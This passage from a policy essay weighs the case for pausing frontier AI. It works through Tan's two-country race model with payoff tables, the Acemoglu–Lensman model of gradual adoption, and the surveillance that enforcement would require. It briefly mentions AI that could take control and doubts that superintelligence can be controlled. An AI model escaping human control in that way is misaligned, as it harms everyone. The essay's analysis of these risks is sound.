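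Narayanan and Kapoor published this on 10 November, the day Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatically faster AI research. Both they and Anthropic could be right, because METR's measurements at Anthropic came mostly from tasks with clear answers, while the rejected papers were a test of messier work. By their own condition, Narayanan and Kapoor will have reason to reconsider if agents start writing papers that pass such reviews.

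The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can eventually do everything people can. Even that disagreement may be fairly narrow. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, describes a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about whether, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil, the sceptic, put the probability at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. They agreed that society needs a realistic plan in either case.

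Resilience could be part of that plan without replacing limits on research. Narayanan and Kapoor propose early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government, all of which would help whether or not superhuman AI is near. They also cautiously favour making powerful models widely available, including through open releases. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so governments should be ready to change course. However, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, even if policy changes.

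### Racing under a shared risk

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it argued that if careful developers stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace of AI development. Tan (2026) makes a similar argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a mathematical model of two countries racing to deploy AI. The first to succeed gains nearly all the benefits, but if the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe.

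Let *V* be the value of safe AI to the winner, *I* the cost of building it, *D* the damage from a catastrophe, and π the probability that the AI is safe. If second place is worth nothing, the expected payoffs are:

Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The leader's payoff minus the follower's is π*V* − *I*. The catastrophe cancels out because each country suffers it whoever causes it. A country that is sure its rival will build AI should therefore try to get there first whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

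Suppose AI costs 10 to build, has a 90% chance of being safe, and is worth 100 to the winner if it is safe. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, and for simplicity the loser spends nothing. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a smaller and a larger catastrophe. It extends Tan's example by letting both countries hold back.

| What happens | Catastrophe costs 600 | Catastrophe costs 2,000 |
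|---|---|---|
| Neither country builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country builds | 20 | −120 |
| Only the rival builds | −60 | −200 |
| Both race | −20 | −160 |

In both columns, a country does 80 better by building first than by letting its rival build first. But in the right-hand column, the country that builds first still expects to lose 120. Tan calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region", which widens as the catastrophe gets worse. With the larger catastrophe, AI would have to be worth about 233 to justify the gamble on its merits, but only about 11 to make building first better than letting the rival do so.

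The size of the catastrophe matters if the rival might hold back. With the smaller catastrophe, building is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and end up with −20, although both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the larger catastrophe, a country that trusts its rival to hold back should also hold back, since 0 is better than −120. Each races only if it expects the other to race. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches this more hopeful result: mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes countries before a race begins, whereas Tan's describes a race already under way.

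The race argument is a strong one against either side stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. But the argument doesn't show that an agreement with inspections would fail, and if anything it gives both sides a reason to want one. The main question is whether the competitors can still convince each other that they will stop.

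A country is even more tempted to race if it considers itself more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own AI would be safe with 90% probability and the rival's with only 80%. With the larger catastrophe, leading is now 280 better than following, and 200 of that comes from fear of the rival's carelessness. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and finds similar reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, although the three companies can't all be the most careful.

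Tan's results also depend on second place being worth almost nothing. In the example, a country would have no reason to race if the follower could expect more than about 44% of the value. It is uncertain whether the payoff from superhuman AI would be so one-sided, but leaders may race because they believe it would be. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

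Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in. Promises are easy to make, and the delays since then have been short. But OpenAI twice paused work on valuable models after incidents, which is hard to explain if developers always see racing as their only rational choice.

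A country also needs to keep its lead if it wants to be able to slow down later. Christiano argues that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If China stole a powerful system, the companies might feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. On this view, temporarily limiting research helps a country win the race safely. Lifland adds that a pause would show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

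### A model in which slower is better

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a planner who decides how quickly each sector of the economy adopts a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. The planner doesn't know whether the technology is dangerous, but becomes more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster. The best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually starting slowly and then speeding up.

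Suppose the technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous and, if it is dangerous, a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 3.5% after five years without a disaster and about 1.2% after ten. A planner who waits before adopting the technology widely can therefore adopt it with much more confidence.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and increases with the technology's productivity.

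Their result depends on several assumptions. They assume that sectors may be unable to abandon the technology after a disaster once they have adopted it, so keeping some sectors out leaves some that can still function without it. They also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not they adopt the technology widely. If people learn mainly by using it, faster adoption is generally better, according to another economist, Joshua Gans, whose work Gan summarises. Finally, they assume that the planner has no rival, whereas the race argument depends on there being one.

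The assumption about learning is the most doubtful when the risk is extinction, because years without incident from weak AI systems provide little evidence about a system that could take control. The model also concerns adoption, so it supports slow release and limited internal use more than a ban on training.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Some people oppose limits because they think researchers must work with powerful AI to learn how it fails. Stronger models might also do much of the safety research. In the interview with Patel, Christiano says that no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find a solution while progress is accelerating. If that is the best hope, stopping before AIs can do the work might mean never solving the problem.

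Safety researchers can study the strongest existing models without anyone building stronger ones. METR's doubts about the evidence on Anthropic's July models suggest that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting who may develop powerful AI would leave only a few companies' researchers with the deep access that safety work requires. That is a good reason to give outside researchers access, which a government could require without allowing larger training runs. The case for building stronger models will improve if researchers run out of useful questions they can answer with today's.

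For now, a shortage of computing power may be a bigger obstacle to safety research. Gan's model starts with a company that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and only 5% for safety. These shares are assumptions, but Gan also looks at one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than paying customers. With such figures, Gan finds that taking computing power from capability research is a cheaper way to expand safety work than taking it from customers. Slowing capability research could then help safety research directly.

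Another objection is that a pause might make later progress more abrupt, because chip factories would keep running while developers waited. If computing power doubles every six months, as it does in Gan's scenario, it would grow 16-fold during a two-year pause. Developers could then skip to much stronger models without building the intermediate ones that might have shown warning signs. A six-week pause would add only about 17%, too little to make much difference.

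This is a serious problem for a long pause that covers only training. Governments could reduce it by limiting chip production or by raising the training limit in steps when the pause ends. The pause that Scher and colleagues propose is safer in this respect because it also covers research, but that makes it much harder to enforce.

### The price of enforcement

Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, answered Hendrycks's call for a pause by saying that a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". The blog post *AI doomers will doom us* describes how such a state might grow. Its police would have to search for secret chip factories and watch for unusual electricity use, and the body in charge, free of democratic checks, would soon claim authority over other technologies. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer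 and Luke Kemp raise the related worry that a popular way of thinking about existential risk can justify "exceptional actions" to prevent it.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows that these fears have some basis. To find existing chips, governments would combine the work of intelligence agencies with supply records, power-use monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblower reports. They would also interview researchers to check for banned work and, if necessary, disrupt attempts to build superintelligence.

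Few people would notice the controls on hardware at first, because the smallest group of chips that would have to be in a monitored building cost about $500,000 in 2025. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper each year. At that rate, a capability that costs $500,000 today would cost $500 in three years. The critics are right that a long ban would need intrusive controls, either on ordinary computers or, as in the draft, on research into cheaper methods.

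Scher and colleagues concede that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course carries more, since powerful AI could give governments the means for mass surveillance and police-state oppression. Inspecting data centres seems less of a threat to liberty than that, but policing research for decades might be at least as great a threat.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue on principle that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to banning an activity that endangers only those who choose it. But frontier research may endanger everyone, and the belief that it is safe enough is just as controversial. People who never agreed to the risk could appeal to the same principle.

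Opponents of restrictions also worry that if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many products will rely on the same models and share their flaws. Computer worms in the 2000s spread widely in this way because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Those few companies would also gain economic and political power. A total ban on larger models would give nobody that advantage, but a licensing system would have to guard against it.

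Ball points out that rules written for large firms can hurt small ones. A threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will cover many ordinary ones in a few years, including models from firms that can't afford to comply. Thresholds can also miss dangerous models. Several failed to cover the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Ball would regulate the leading companies as a whole, including their research practices and the models they use internally.

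Under Ball's proposal, private bodies authorised and overseen by government would certify companies' safety practices. Companies would join voluntarily and in return be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This could work well for fraud and cyberattacks, where companies have reason to fear being sued. It would do much less to prevent extinction, because nobody could sue afterwards, and a company willing to take that risk could choose not to join. Ball doesn't claim that his proposal offers complete control, which he thinks is impossible.

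Restrictions would also deprive people of some of AI's benefits. In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned that precautionary rules would make AI worse and more expensive and weaken a country's economy and security. In a debate described in Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, More argued that without advanced AI, ageing will kill everyone now alive. Bostrom starts from the same premise when he calculates the harm from delay.

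The number of lives lost to a pause depends on what is slowing medical progress. Kapoor and colleagues note that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so faster drug discovery may not produce new treatments much sooner. Reforming trials might at first save more lives than building stronger models. This makes a short pause seem less harmful, but if curing ageing requires superhuman AI, a pause of several decades would lead to a great many deaths.

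Governments could limit some of these drawbacks by putting an end date on any restriction. *The Proactionary Principle* recommends that decision-makers set a time to review each decision, far enough ahead for conditions to have changed. A fixed review date would make it harder for officials to keep emergency powers indefinitely. An end date would work less well if the restriction lapsed automatically, because companies could stockpile chips and plan a large training run for that day.
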